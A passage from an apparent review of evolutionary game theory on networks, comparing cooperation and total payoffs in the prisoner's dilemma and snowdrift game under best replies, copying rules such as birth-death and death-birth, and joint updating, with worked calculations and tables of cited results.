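On small networks, one can work out the full table of transitions between profiles. *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* writes this table as a(t + 1) = La(t), where a(t) is a column of 2ⁿ entries with a single 1 marking the current profile, and L is a matrix whose columns show which profile follows each current one. Qi and colleagues build such matrices from a smaller table of each player's next move. For the snowdrift game on a ring, this smaller table needs only four rows, one for each combination of the two neighbours' moves. The player cooperates if both neighbours defect and defects in the other three cases.

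Applying these four rows to all 64 profiles on the ring of six gives the following results for synchronous play.

| Where play ends | Starting profiles | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating equilibrium | 8 | 36 |
| Equilibrium with two opposite cooperators | 3 | 24 |
| Cycle between one cooperator and four | 30 | 12 and 36, averaging 24 |
| Cycle between no cooperators and six | 17 | 0 and 36, averaging 18 |
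| Cycle between two pairs of adjacent cooperators | 6 | 18 |

Of the 64 starting profiles, 11 lead to an equilibrium and the other 53 lead to a cycle. Every profile reaches its equilibrium or cycle in at most one step, although the general bound for this network is 36 steps. Even the cycles with the lowest payoffs average 18, compared with 12 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same method works if a randomly chosen player revises each time, except that the columns of L now contain probabilities. Suppose everyone starts by defecting. The first player to revise cooperates, and its two neighbours then have no reason to change. With probability 1/3, the middle one of the three players left is the next to cooperate, which gives the equilibrium with two opposite cooperators. Otherwise, play ends in the alternating profile. The expected total payoff is therefore (1/3)·24 + (2/3)·36 = 32. On a very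 long ring, the same process ends with about 43% of players cooperating and about 86% of the maximum total payoff.

If everyone on the ring of six starts by cooperating in the snowdrift game, play ends in the alternating profile about 61% of the time, and the expected total payoff is about 31.3. The players need about 9.6 revisions on average to get to a stable profile, counting those in which the chosen player keeps its move. In the prisoner's dilemma they need 6·H(6) = 14.7 on average, because every player has to switch to defecting, while in the snowdrift game some can keep cooperating.

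### Best replies on a lattice

In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues simulated best replies on a square lattice of 10,000 players, each with four or eight neighbours. They used the cost-sharing snowdrift game, whose threshold is 1 − r, with r = c/(2b − c) as before. In each round, the players took turns in random order, and a player who could gain by switching did so with probability p.

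With eight neighbours, the share of cooperators quickly settled at about 0.7 for r = 0.2 and 0.3 for r = 0.8. Lowering p slowed convergence but did not change the final share, and the initial share of cooperators made little difference. Sysi-Aho and colleagues note that p would matter more if all players revised at the same time, because p = 1 could then cause oscillations, which a small enough p should damp.

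They also show that the share of cooperators at equilibrium must lie between (1 − r)/(2 − r) and 1/(1 + r). For the snowdrift matrix used here, r = 2/3, so the limits are 1/4 and 3/5. The limits are narrower when each player has four neighbours, because the number of cooperating neighbours must be a whole number. Each cooperator then has three or four defecting neighbours, and each defector has two to four cooperating ones. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from both ends gives 4x ≥ 2(1 − x) and 3x ≤ 4(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators, so x is between 1/3 and 4/7.

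At most a third of the links therefore join two defectors. Each of the remaining links earns its two players a combined 6, so players average at least 2 per interaction at any equilibrium on this lattice, compared with 5/3 at equilibrium in a well-mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, players end up with 1 per interaction in both settings.

A lattice lowers cooperation when r is near 0 and raises it when r is near 1. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators is 1 − r, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as r rises. On the lattice it falls in steps, because each player's choice depends on how many neighbours cooperate, which is a whole number. With eight neighbours and r just above 0, a player defects only if all eight cooperate, and the arrangements that Sysi-Aho and colleagues examined have at most 8/9 cooperators. With r just below 1, players still cooperate if all their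 neighbours defect, so at least 1/9 of them cooperate.

The final patterns were irregular and varied from run to run, but cooperation survived at every r. Sysi-Aho and colleagues contrast this with earlier lattice simulations based on imitation, where cooperators died out once r was high enough. They conclude that the effect of a lattice on the snowdrift game depends on how players update.

### How many equilibria, and how long to reach one

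The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium on every network, but the snowdrift game can have very many. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025) counts 1,221,537 equilibria on a chain of 50 players with a threshold of 0.37. The threshold of 1/3 used here gives the same count, because players with one or two neighbours respond identically under both. At equilibrium, successive cooperators are two or three places apart. The number of equilibria for n players is therefore the number for n − 2 plus the number for n − 3, and each extra player multiplies the total by about 1.32.

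Less regular networks can have far fewer equilibria. Qiu and colleagues checked all 1,048,576 strategy profiles in each of 20,000 games on random networks of 20 players with random thresholds. Every game had at least one equilibrium, and the average was 7.26.

Xia and colleagues also measured how many times players switch moves before reaching an equilibrium. They used networks of 30 players with an average degree of 4, started each player on a random move and let one randomly chosen player revise at a time. They mostly analysed a game in which both players get the same payoff for choosing different moves. The equilibria and switching times depend only on the threshold, so they also apply to a snowdrift game with the same threshold, but the total payoffs do not.

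| Feature of the network | Number of equilibria | Switches before equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| More triangles of mutual neighbours | More | Fewer |
| More links concentrated on a few hubs | Fewer | More |
| Longer average path between players | More | Fewer |

Their explanation is that when there are many possible equilibria, players tend to start close to one. Hubs reduce the number of equilibria, because once they settle on a move, most of the other players have to make the opposite one. In networks with strong hubs, a few equilibria therefore attract most of the runs, and in those equilibria the hubs tend to make the same move. When connections are spread more evenly, the runs don't concentrate on a few equilibria.

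These patterns have exceptions. A network of two groups in which each player is linked to everyone in the other group typically has only two equilibria. The number of equilibria can also jump when the threshold times a common degree is a whole number, because many players are then indifferent between their two actions. With the snowdrift matrix here, this happens when that degree is a multiple of 3.

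In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these features matters. Starting from random moves, about half the players switch once, and the rest never do.

### When players can solve the problem alone

Some cooperation always survives in the snowdrift game because a player whose neighbours all defect does best to cooperate. A third option can remove this incentive. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026), players can also choose an "individual solution", which costs c_I and yields b − c_I whatever the other player does. Two cooperators each bear a cost of c, and a lone cooperator bears 2c. Because c_I is more than c but less than 2c, a player with no cooperating neighbours prefers the individual solution to cooperating.

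Takesue ran simulations on a square lattice with c = 1 and four neighbours per player. Players usually chose the best reply but sometimes made mistakes. The runs ended with everyone using the individual solution, with all three strategies coexisting, or with only cooperators and defectors, apart from rare random changes.

A rough calculation for a player with one cooperating neighbour predicts when cooperation can survive. Cooperating gives a payoff of 4b − 7, defecting gives b, and the individual solution gives 4(b − c_I). Cooperating is best if b > 7/3 and c_I > 7/4, and these limits matched the simulations well for b up to about 3. At higher b, cooperation can survive at lower c_I, because cooperating is then the better reply even with two cooperating neighbours.

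When everyone uses the individual solution, players can earn much less than they would by cooperating. With b = 2.2 and c_I = 1.5, for example, they earn 0.7 per interaction, compared with 1.2 under full cooperation.

For k neighbours, the two conditions become b > (2k − 1)/(k − 1) and c_I > (2k − 1)/k.

| Neighbours | Benefit b must exceed | Individual cost c_I must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
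| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.875 |

Having fewer neighbours thus lets cooperation survive against a cheaper individual solution, but only if the benefit of cooperation is larger.

With four neighbours, the individual solution almost disappears when b exceeds 5. Below that, a player with four defecting neighbours can keep using it. If the other three neighbours of each defector cooperate, defecting yields 3b and cooperating yields 4b − 5. The defectors therefore do better to cooperate once b exceeds 5, and the player in the middle then gives up the individual solution. On a ring, about a quarter of the players keep using it even when b is very large. Under best replies, having few neighbours often narrowed the range of payoffs at which cooperators survive, whereas in earlier work on the same game with imitation, Takesue found that networks widened it.

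## What happens to cooperation and total payoff when players copy successful neighbours?

Copying successful neighbours can preserve some cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where players who make best replies always end up all defecting. In the snowdrift game, copying can leave more or fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, depending on small details of the copying rule. With the snowdrift payoffs used here and four neighbours per player, theory predicts that 70% of players cooperate under one common rule and 17% under another. Under the second rule, players earn less than they would in the prisoner's dilemma, which cannot happen at equilibrium when players make best replies.

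### Four copying rules

Most studies use one of these rules or a close relative:

- Imitating the best neighbour: a player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, provided that neighbour earned more than the player did.
- Comparing with one random neighbour: a player draws one neighbour at random, and the larger that neighbour's payoff advantage, the more likely the player is to copy it.
- Death-birth: a randomly chosen player gives up its move, and its neighbours compete to replace it, each with a chance proportional to its fitness.
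- Birth-death: one player wins a draw across the whole population, in which chances are proportional to fitness, and a random neighbour of the winner takes on its move.

The last two names come from biology, where a neighbour's offspring takes the place of a player that has died.

The replicator rule described earlier is a strict form of random comparison, because players never copy a neighbour who has done worse. The Fermi rule is a looser form that allows such copying. A player copies its chosen neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. When β is large, players nearly always copy a neighbour who earned more and almost never copy one who earned less. When β is close to 0, they copy with probability close to 1/2, almost regardless of payoffs.

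In the death-birth and birth-death rules, fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. If w is 1, fitness equals payoff. If w is close to 0 ("weak selection"), payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied.

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, points out that birth-death updating, taken literally, requires knowing the fitness of everyone in the population. The other three rules need only local information.

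### How a border moves

Suppose cooperators fill one half of a square lattice and defectors the other half, with a straight border between them. If each player has four neighbours, players near the border earn these totals with the payoffs used here:

| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator on the border | 9 | 10 |
| Defector on the border | 8 | 5 |
| First defector to switch to cooperation | 3 | 6 |
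| Defector beside the new cooperator | 12 | 10 |
| Defector in front of the new cooperator | 8 | 5 |

In both games, cooperators on the border earn more than the defectors facing them, so those defectors have a reason to copy them. If each player compares itself with one random neighbour, the defectors switch at different times, and the first to switch has three defecting neighbours.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this new cooperator earns only 3. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours each and earn 12, more than the new cooperator or the cooperators on the old border. The new cooperator is likely to switch back, and some of the border cooperators may start defecting too.

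In the snowdrift game, the new cooperator earns 6. It may still copy one of the defectors beside it, who earn 10, but the defector in front of it earns only 5 and may copy it. Cooperation can therefore spread outwards in a thin branch. EvoLudo describes similar patterns in simulations that start from a straight stripe of cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, small compact clusters break away from the stripe. In the snowdrift game, cooperators send out branches while defectors hollow out the stripe, leaving a skeleton of cooperators.

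If everyone copies their most successful neighbour at the same time, the whole row of defectors at the border switches to cooperation together. The border stays straight, so no new cooperator is left exposed.

With eight neighbours per player, a border cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma earns 15 and a border defector earns 20, so the defectors no longer switch. If players copy their highest-earning neighbour, the border cooperators don't switch either, because the cooperators just behind them have eight cooperating neighbours and earn 24. If players instead compare themselves with a random neighbour, a border cooperator sometimes draws a defector and copies it. In the snowdrift game, border cooperators earn 18 and border defectors earn 15, so cooperation can still spread.

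### Clusters on lattices

*Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (Hauert and Doebeli, 2004) compared the two games on a lattice where players followed the replicator rule. The main finding, according to the accompanying tutorial, *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), is that the lattice helped cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. According to EvoLudo, this pattern held on lattices with three, four, six or eight neighbours per player, and with both synchronous and asynchronous updating.

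In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive if they earn enough from each other to make up for their losses to defectors. Doebeli and Hauert estimate when a few cooperators can spread among defectors in the donation game. A rare cooperator has, on average, about one cooperating neighbour. If it has n neighbours, it receives the benefit b once and pays the cost c for each neighbour, while most defectors earn nothing. Cooperators can therefore spread if b > nc.

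With eight neighbours, this means that c/b must be below 0.125. Fu and colleagues found a limit of about 0.15 in simulations with eight neighbours, which corresponds to about T = 1.18 and S = −0.18. The prisoner's dilemma used here has a much higher T (2) and a much lower S (−1/2), so cooperators should die out under the same rule.

Fu and colleagues started with a small square of cooperators in the middle of a lattice of defectors. Players revised their strategies one at a time, using the replicator rule. The cost ratio was defined as c/b in the prisoner's dilemma and c/(2b − c) in the snowdrift game, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

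| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators spread as one connected cluster | Ratio below 0.06 | Ratio below 0.35 |
| Cooperators split into many clusters | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.78 |
| Shape of these clusters | Compact | Thin and branching, then mostly one or two players |
| Cooperators die out | Above about 0.15 | Above about 0.78 |
| Typical cluster size near the limit | About 60 | One or two |

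Cooperators invaded in two phases. At first, their number hardly grew, but their arrangement changed quickly until it reached a local balance with nearby defectors. The cooperators then spread outwards, and their number grew roughly as the square of time, as the area of an expanding patch does. Higher cost ratios slowed this growth in both games.

The size of the starting square mattered a lot in the prisoner's dilemma, especially near the limit. It made no difference in the snowdrift game, where even one cooperator could survive below a ratio of about 0.78. With R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + v and S = 1 − v, a lone cooperator with eight neighbours earns 8(1 − v), and each defector next to it earns 1 + v. The cooperator earns at least as much as each defector if v is at most 7/9, which gives the limit of about 0.78.

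With the snowdrift payoffs used here (v = 2/3), each defector next to a lone cooperator earns 5. A lone cooperator with eight neighbours earns 8, so it can survive, but one with four neighbours earns only 4. A player making best replies would keep cooperating in both cases, because it would earn nothing by defecting. Under the copying rule, the four-neighbour cooperator may switch anyway, because it sees that defectors earn more but ignores that their payoff comes from its own cooperation.

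For snowdrift ratios below 0.1, almost everyone on the lattice cooperated. Between 0.1 and 0.78, the share of cooperators was lower than in a well-mixed population, often by more than ten percentage points. Above 0.78, no one cooperated, even though a well-mixed population would keep some cooperators at any ratio below 1.

Fu and colleagues also measured how often cooperators had other cooperators as neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator always had at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. In the snowdrift game, cooperators had mostly defecting neighbours once the ratio passed about 0.32. However, if fewer than half the players cooperate, a cooperator would have mostly defecting neighbours even in a random arrangement, so this result alone does not prove that cooperators are more spread out than they would be by chance.

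In the donation game, each cooperator that survives because of clustering adds the same amount to the total payoff on a lattice. In the snowdrift game used here, the two players on a link average 3 if at least one of them cooperates and get nothing otherwise. If a share x of the players on a lattice cooperate, at most a share 2x of the links include a cooperator, so the average payoff per interaction is at most 6x.

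A drop of ten percentage points from the well-mixed share of 33% would leave 23% of players cooperating. The average payoff across all players would then be at most 1.4, however the cooperators were arranged, compared with 1.67 in a well-mixed population. If the share of cooperators fell below one in six, the average would be less than the 1 per interaction that defectors earn in the prisoner's dilemma.

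### A replicator equation for networks

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, worked out what copying does on a large network where every player has the same degree k, with k at least 3. They assumed weak selection and used pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours make the same move but ignores correlations over longer distances. The approximation works best when the network has few short loops, as in a large random network with equal degrees.

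Under these assumptions, the share of each move follows the replicator equation with a modified payoff matrix:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) − φ].

Here aᵢⱼ is the payoff of move i against move j, bᵢⱼ is a correction for the network, and φ is the average payoff that random pairs would earn. With only cooperation and defection, the correction is a single number, m. It raises S to S + m and lowers T to T − m, leaving R and P unchanged. Cooperators spread when

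f_C − f_D + m > 0,

where f_C and f_D are the well-mixed payoffs.

Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, gives the corrections for three rules, which for these two moves become:

| Copying rule | Correction m |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | (R + S − T − P) / (k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

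"Imitation" here means a version of death-birth in which the player can either keep its own move or copy a neighbour's, depending on their payoffs. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the Fermi rule with small β has the same correction as birth-death. All the corrections shrink as the number of neighbours, k, grows, and on a highly connected network the equation becomes the ordinary replicator equation.

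The correction for random comparison is the easiest to derive. Copying makes neighbours more alike than they would be by chance. Under weak selection, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates is

q = [(k − 2)x + 1] / (k − 1),

where x is the overall share of cooperators.

Only a comparison between a cooperator and a defector can change anything, so consider two such players joined by a link. The cooperator earns S from the defector. By the formula for q, its other k − 1 neighbours amount, on average, to one extra cooperator, who pays it R, and k − 2 players drawn at random from the population. The defector earns T from the cooperator, P from one extra defector, and the rest from k − 2 random players. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore

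(k − 2)(f_C − f_D) + (R + S − T − P).

Dividing by k − 2 gives the condition above, with the birth-death correction. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) extends the approach to games with more than two players. Its equation similarly compares the expected payoff of players making a move with that of players one step away.

With the payoffs used here, R + S is 4 and T + P is 5 in the snowdrift game, so the defector has an extra advantage of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, R + S is 3 and T + P is 6, so the extra advantage is 3. Swapping the two lowest payoffs changes both sums because the cooperator's sum includes S and the defector's includes P.

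### Why death-birth is kinder to cooperators

Under birth-death updating, a cooperator and a defector competing for the same place are always neighbours, so the cooperator has helped its own rival, as Hauert explains. Under death-birth updating, the rivals are both neighbours of the player whose strategy is being replaced, but usually not of each other. A cooperator's help therefore goes mostly to players it isn't competing with at that moment.

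In the death-birth correction, the payoffs for matching moves, R and P, count k + 1 times as much as S and T. With four neighbours, the calculation for the snowdrift game is

m = (5·3 + 1 − 5) / 10 = 1.1.

The well-mixed difference f_C − f_D is 1 − 3x, where x is the share of cooperators. Each update rule adds a term m to this difference, and the share settles where 1 − 3x + m = 0. Death-birth has m = 1.1, which gives x = 0.7. Birth-death has m = −1/2, which gives x = 1/6, or about 0.17. Imitation has m = 9/14, which gives x of about 0.55. Cassese's formulas for the hawk-dove game also give 0.70 under death-birth and 0.55 under imitation when V = 4 and C = 6, which match the snowdrift matrix here.

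In the prisoner's dilemma, f_C − f_D is −(1 + x), so the correction m must exceed 1 for cooperators to spread from a small start. With four neighbours, m is −1.5 under birth-death, −0.07 under imitation and 0.5 under death-birth, so everyone ends up defecting under all three rules. Changing the number of neighbours does not change this outcome, because even with three neighbours m is 0.75 under death-birth, which is still below 1.

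A higher reward for mutual cooperation, R, would help cooperators. If R were 4 instead of 3, the prisoner's dilemma would be a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. The death-birth correction for four neighbours would then be exactly 1, which would cancel the defectors' advantage at every x. Any further increase in R would let cooperators take over.

This agrees with the general rule Ohtsuki and Nowak derive for donation games. Cooperators take over if b/c > k under death-birth and if b/c > k + 2 under imitation. Under birth-death they always die out. In prisoner's dilemmas that are not donation games, cooperators and defectors may also coexist, or the winner may depend on the starting share of cooperators. For example, with T = 8, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, death-birth on a network of degree 3 leads to an even split between cooperators and defectors.

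### From shares to payoffs

To find the average payoff, we also need to know how often cooperators and defectors are neighbours. With four neighbours, the probability q that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates is (2x + 1)/3. Under death-birth, x is 0.7 and q is 0.8. The links in the snowdrift game therefore divide as follows:

- CC links: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%;
- CD links: 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 28%;
- DD links: the remaining 16%.

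CC and CD links make up 84% of all links, so the average payoff per interaction is 3 × 0.84 = 2.52. Under birth-death, x is 1/6 and q is 4/9, so about 74% of links join two defectors and the average payoff per interaction is 3 × 0.26 = 0.78.

The same steps give the following results for other degrees. In each cell, the share of cooperators comes first and the average payoff second.

| Neighbours per player | Birth-death | Imitation | Death-birth |
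|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0%; 0 | 67%; 2.33 | 100%; 3 |
| 4 | 17%; 0.78 | 55%; 2.14 | 70%; 2.52 |
| 8 | 28%; 1.35 | 44%; 1.95 | 48%; 2.07 |
| Well-mixed population | 33%; 1.67 | 33%; 1.67 | 33%; 1.67 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1 throughout the table. Snowdrift players therefore earn more than prisoner's dilemma players under imitation and death-birth. Under birth-death, they earn less if they have three or four neighbours, and more if they have at least five.

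The most extreme case is three neighbours (k = 3), where the same snowdrift game on the same network ends with everyone cooperating under death-birth and everyone defecting under birth-death. This is because the payoffs used here are exactly at the limit for both outcomes. If cooperation cost slightly more, a few players would still defect under death-birth, and if it cost slightly less, a few would still cooperate under birth-death.

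Clustering lowers the payoff from any given share of cooperators in this game. If 70% of players cooperated and neighbours were no more alike than they would be by chance, the average payoff would be 2.73 instead of 2.52. The φ in the equation is this higher figure, so it is more than players on the network earn. With 17% cooperating, a random arrangement would raise the average from 0.78 to 0.92, which is still below the 1 that players earn in the prisoner's dilemma.

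Whether a network raises or lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game depends on the payoffs as well as the update rule. For the cost-sharing version, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that death-birth and imitation updating always raise the share of cooperators above the well-mixed level. Birth-death updating raises it only if b/c is more than 3/2, whatever the number of neighbours. Birth-death therefore lowers the share for the matrix used here, where b/c = 5/4, but would raise it if b were 8 and c still 4.

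The birth-death correction is zero at the limit of 3/2, because R + S equals T + P there. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) also finds that, under birth-death updating, the effect of space on cooperation has the same sign as R + S − T − P.

These predictions apply to weak selection on very large networks. In a finite population, a share such as 17% describes the mix of strategies before one takes over completely. Stronger selection can also change the outcome. Under weak selection, cooperators never survive random comparison in the donation game, but they did survive in the lattice simulations by Fu and colleagues, where payoffs had a strong effect on copying. Those lattices also contained many triangles of mutual neighbours, which pair approximation does not account for.

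Cassese extends the equation to networks of several communities, each with its own degree and few links to the others. The correction for the whole network is the average of the communities' corrections, weighted by community size. In the donation game with death-birth updating, cooperators take over if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above the average degree. On networks with hubs, the result also depends on whether players compare total or average payoffs.

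### Does a network harm cooperation in the snowdrift game?

Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 finding seemed to contradict a 1996 report by Killingback and Doebeli that a lattice increased cooperation in the hawk-dove game. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, trace the disagreement to the copying rules. Players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff in the 1996 study but used the replicator rule in the 2004 study.

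Roca and colleagues reached this conclusion by simulating games across the T–S plane, with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. They placed 10,000 players on lattices with four, six or eight neighbours each, ran several copying rules for 10,000 steps, and repeated each case 100 times. They also used random networks in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of the lattice from that of having few neighbours.

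| Copying rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Almost no effect | Less cooperation |
| Death-birth rule in which a player can keep its own move | Almost no effect | Little effect |
| Imitating the best neighbour | More cooperation | More cooperation |

The gains from imitating the best neighbour were largest on lattices where each player has six or eight neighbours, which contain many triangles. The four-neighbour lattice has no triangles and gave much the same results as a random network of the same degree. Rewiring a few links of a lattice at random hardly changed the final level of cooperation. This rewiring greatly shortens the paths between players but keeps most of the triangles.

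These results limit the claim that clustering helps cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert had called the effect robust, but Roca and colleagues found that it practically disappears across the T–S plane unless players imitate their best neighbour. Both findings can be right. On the eight-neighbour lattice Fu and colleagues studied, cooperators survived only when T was below about 1.18 and S was above about −0.18. These games occupy a small corner of the region Roca and colleagues examined, so they have little effect on an average over the whole region.

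Nowak and May's 1992 lattice simulations, which first made the case that clusters help cooperators survive, also used conditions that favour cooperators. They used the best-neighbour rule and set S and P nearly equal, which puts the game near the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

Roca and colleagues also question whether snowdrift payoffs prevent clusters from forming. Nowak and May saw large clusters right beside the snowdrift region, and the payoffs don't change abruptly at its boundary. If the payoffs alone stopped clusters from growing, the clusters' behaviour should change sharply at the boundary, but it changes smoothly under any one copying rule.

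Their alternative explanation starts from the fact that copying makes cooperators more common in players' neighbourhoods than in the whole population. In the snowdrift game, players stop gaining from cooperation once enough of their neighbours cooperate. If neighbourhoods reach that point early, cooperation stops spreading while the overall share of cooperators is still below the well-mixed level. The same clustering helps cooperators in the stag hunt, where the better reply is to match the other player's move.

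With the replicator rule, the lattice helped snowdrift cooperators only at low cost ratios and eliminated them at high ones. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found the reverse with best replies.

Other details of updating matter less often. Roca and colleagues got very similar results from synchronous and asynchronous updating under the replicator rule. Under the best-neighbour rule, the two differed mainly in snowdrift games with T above about 1.67 and S below about 0.3. The snowdrift game used here (T = 5/3, S = 1/3) is at the edge of that region.

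The number of neighbours that a player consults before copying can also affect whether cooperation and defection coexist. Some small changes to the usual rules help cooperators persist in the prisoner's dilemma but also make them more likely to die out in the snowdrift game. However, when Roca and colleagues had players compare themselves with all their neighbours instead of one, the results changed only slightly.

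In the Fermi rule, β sets the intensity of selection. Lowering β from 10 to 0.1 weakened the lattice's effect, bringing outcomes closer to those in a well-mixed population. At β = 10, the results were similar to those of the replicator rule.

The order in which players update matters more when they can mix cooperation and defection. Hauert describes a version of the lattice model in which each player has its own probability of cooperating and copies other players' probabilities. The lattice again helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, the lattice increased cooperation when players updated one at a time and reduced it when they all updated together.

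## What changes when players also weigh their neighbours' payoffs?

Players who also weigh their neighbours' payoffs can escape mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here and four neighbours each, their average payoff per interaction rises from 1 to 3 once the neighbours' payoffs get more than two-fifths of the weight. Snowdrift players can reach the maximum of 3 without weighing their neighbours' payoffs, as long as they sometimes make changes that lower their own.

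These results apply to players who try to raise their neighbours' payoffs. In other models, players use their neighbours' payoffs only to decide whether to copy a move. That can also help cooperators, but it does not steer players towards a higher total payoff.

### Two neighbours deciding together

In 2010, Szabó and colleagues compared three update rules on a square lattice where everyone has four neighbours and starts with a random move. They set R = 1 and P = 0. Under each rule, a proposed change goes through with a probability of the same form as in the Fermi rule,

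1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/K)),

where the noise K takes the place of 1/β and Δ is a payoff difference that depends on the rule. Most of the simulations used K = 0.25, or β = 4.

| Rule | Proposed change | Δ | Where a chessboard forms at low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A player takes a random neighbour's move | Neighbour's payoff minus own payoff | Nowhere |
| Own best reply | A player tries a random move | Change in own payoff | Snowdrift games only |
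| Joint updating | Two neighbours try a random pair of moves | Change in the pair's summed payoff | Most snowdrift games and many prisoner's dilemmas |

In joint updating, the two players assume that everyone else keeps their current move. The random pair of moves may change both players' moves, one or neither.

A chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors can't last when players copy their neighbours, because each cooperator sees only defectors, all of whom earn more than it does. If each player chooses its own best reply, the pattern can last only in the snowdrift game, where a cooperator surrounded by defectors gains nothing by switching. When a pair decides together, it also counts what one player's cooperation earns the other, and this can be enough to keep that player cooperating.

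The three rules give very different payoffs in the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, where S = P = 0 and only T varies. Under copying, everyone cooperates when T is below 0.942 and everyone defects when T is above 1.074. Between these values, some players cooperate and others defect. When each player chooses the best reply for its own payoff, about 22.65% still cooperate at high T, because a player surrounded by defectors earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. Joint updating produces a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors when T is above about 1.41.

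At T = 2.5, these patterns imply the following payoffs, summed over a player's four neighbours:

| Rule | Pattern | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | All defect | 0 |
| Own best reply | Scattered cooperators | About 2.3 |
| Joint updating | Chessboard | About 5 |

The maximum at T = 2.5 is 5, so joint updating does about as well as possible.

### The transition at T = 5/4

With very little noise, the chessboard in the weak prisoner's dilemma appears at T = 5/4 instead of 1.41. When everyone cooperates, two neighbours earn 4 each, or 8 together. If one of them defects, it earns 4T and its partner earns 3. The pair therefore gains if 4T + 3 > 8, or T > 5/4.

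Starting from a chessboard of cooperators and defectors gives the same limit. A defector and a neighbouring cooperator earn 4T together. If the defector switches to cooperation, it earns 4 and its partner earns 1, so the switch raises their combined payoff if T < 5/4. Full defection is unstable both above and below this limit, because a player can start cooperating without lowering its own payoff and give its partner T. Szabó and colleagues confirmed the transition in simulations at several low noise levels.

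Between T = 5/4 and T = 2, however, joint updating lowers the total payoff. When one player defects in a population of cooperators, that player and the neighbour it updates with gain 4T − 5 together, but the defector's other three neighbours lose 1 each. The total changes by 4T − 8, which is negative when T < 2. As T passes 5/4, the average payoff per player therefore falls from 4 to 2.5, even though each pair gains when it switches.

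The same comparisons work for other values of S. At low noise, joint updating replaces full cooperation with a chessboard if 4T + S > 5, and cooperators can enter a population of defectors if T + 4S > 0. The snowdrift game used here (T = 5/3, S = 1/3) meets both conditions, so its players should form a chessboard and earn the maximum of 3 per interaction.

The prisoner's dilemma used here (T = 2, S = −1/2) is on the second boundary. In the original payoffs, a player surrounded by defectors loses 4 by cooperating and its partner gains 4. Players can therefore switch freely between cooperating and defecting, provided no two cooperators are adjacent. The same is true in the weak prisoner's dilemma at high T when players choose the best reply for their own payoff, so the share of cooperators at low noise should also be about 22.65%. That would give an average payoff of 1.68 per interaction, compared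 with 1 when everyone defects.

In this prisoner's dilemma, joint updating favours cooperation when players have two or three neighbours and leads to universal defection when they have five or more. This is because a lone cooperator with k neighbours loses k, while its partner still gains only 4. Angus and Newton (2020), in *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks*, found a similar pattern when players of the prisoner's dilemma sometimes chose their moves together. Even fairly rare opportunities to do so sustained cooperation, and the effect was larger when each player had few neighbours.

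### Frozen patterns and growing domains

A random starting profile first develops into chessboard patches, called domains, in different parts of the lattice. Some domains have cooperators on the white squares and others have them on the black squares. Where the two kinds meet, some neighbours make the same move.

Szabó and colleagues followed this process in a snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, on a lattice of 16 million players. They measured time in sweeps. Each player gets an average of one chance to revise per sweep.

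| Rule | Changes that lower payoff | What happens to the average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Own best reply | Forbidden | Stops rising after about 15 sweeps, below 4 |
| Own best reply | Allowed, but rare | Approaches 4 |
| Joint updating | Forbidden | Approaches 4 |
| Joint updating | Allowed, but rare | Approaches 4 |

In the three cases that approach 4, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of sweeps, so halving it takes four times as many sweeps. The shortfall comes entirely from the boundaries between domains. The typical width of a domain grows as √t, so the amount of boundary per player falls as 1/√t.

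Uniform cooperation would also earn 4 per player in this game, because S + T = 2R. The average payoff falls short of 4 by four times the share of links that join two defectors. The players end up in a chessboard pattern because a player with four cooperating neighbours earns 6 by defecting and only 4 by cooperating. That player's switch to defection leaves the total unchanged, because it gains 2 and its four neighbours lose 0.5 each.

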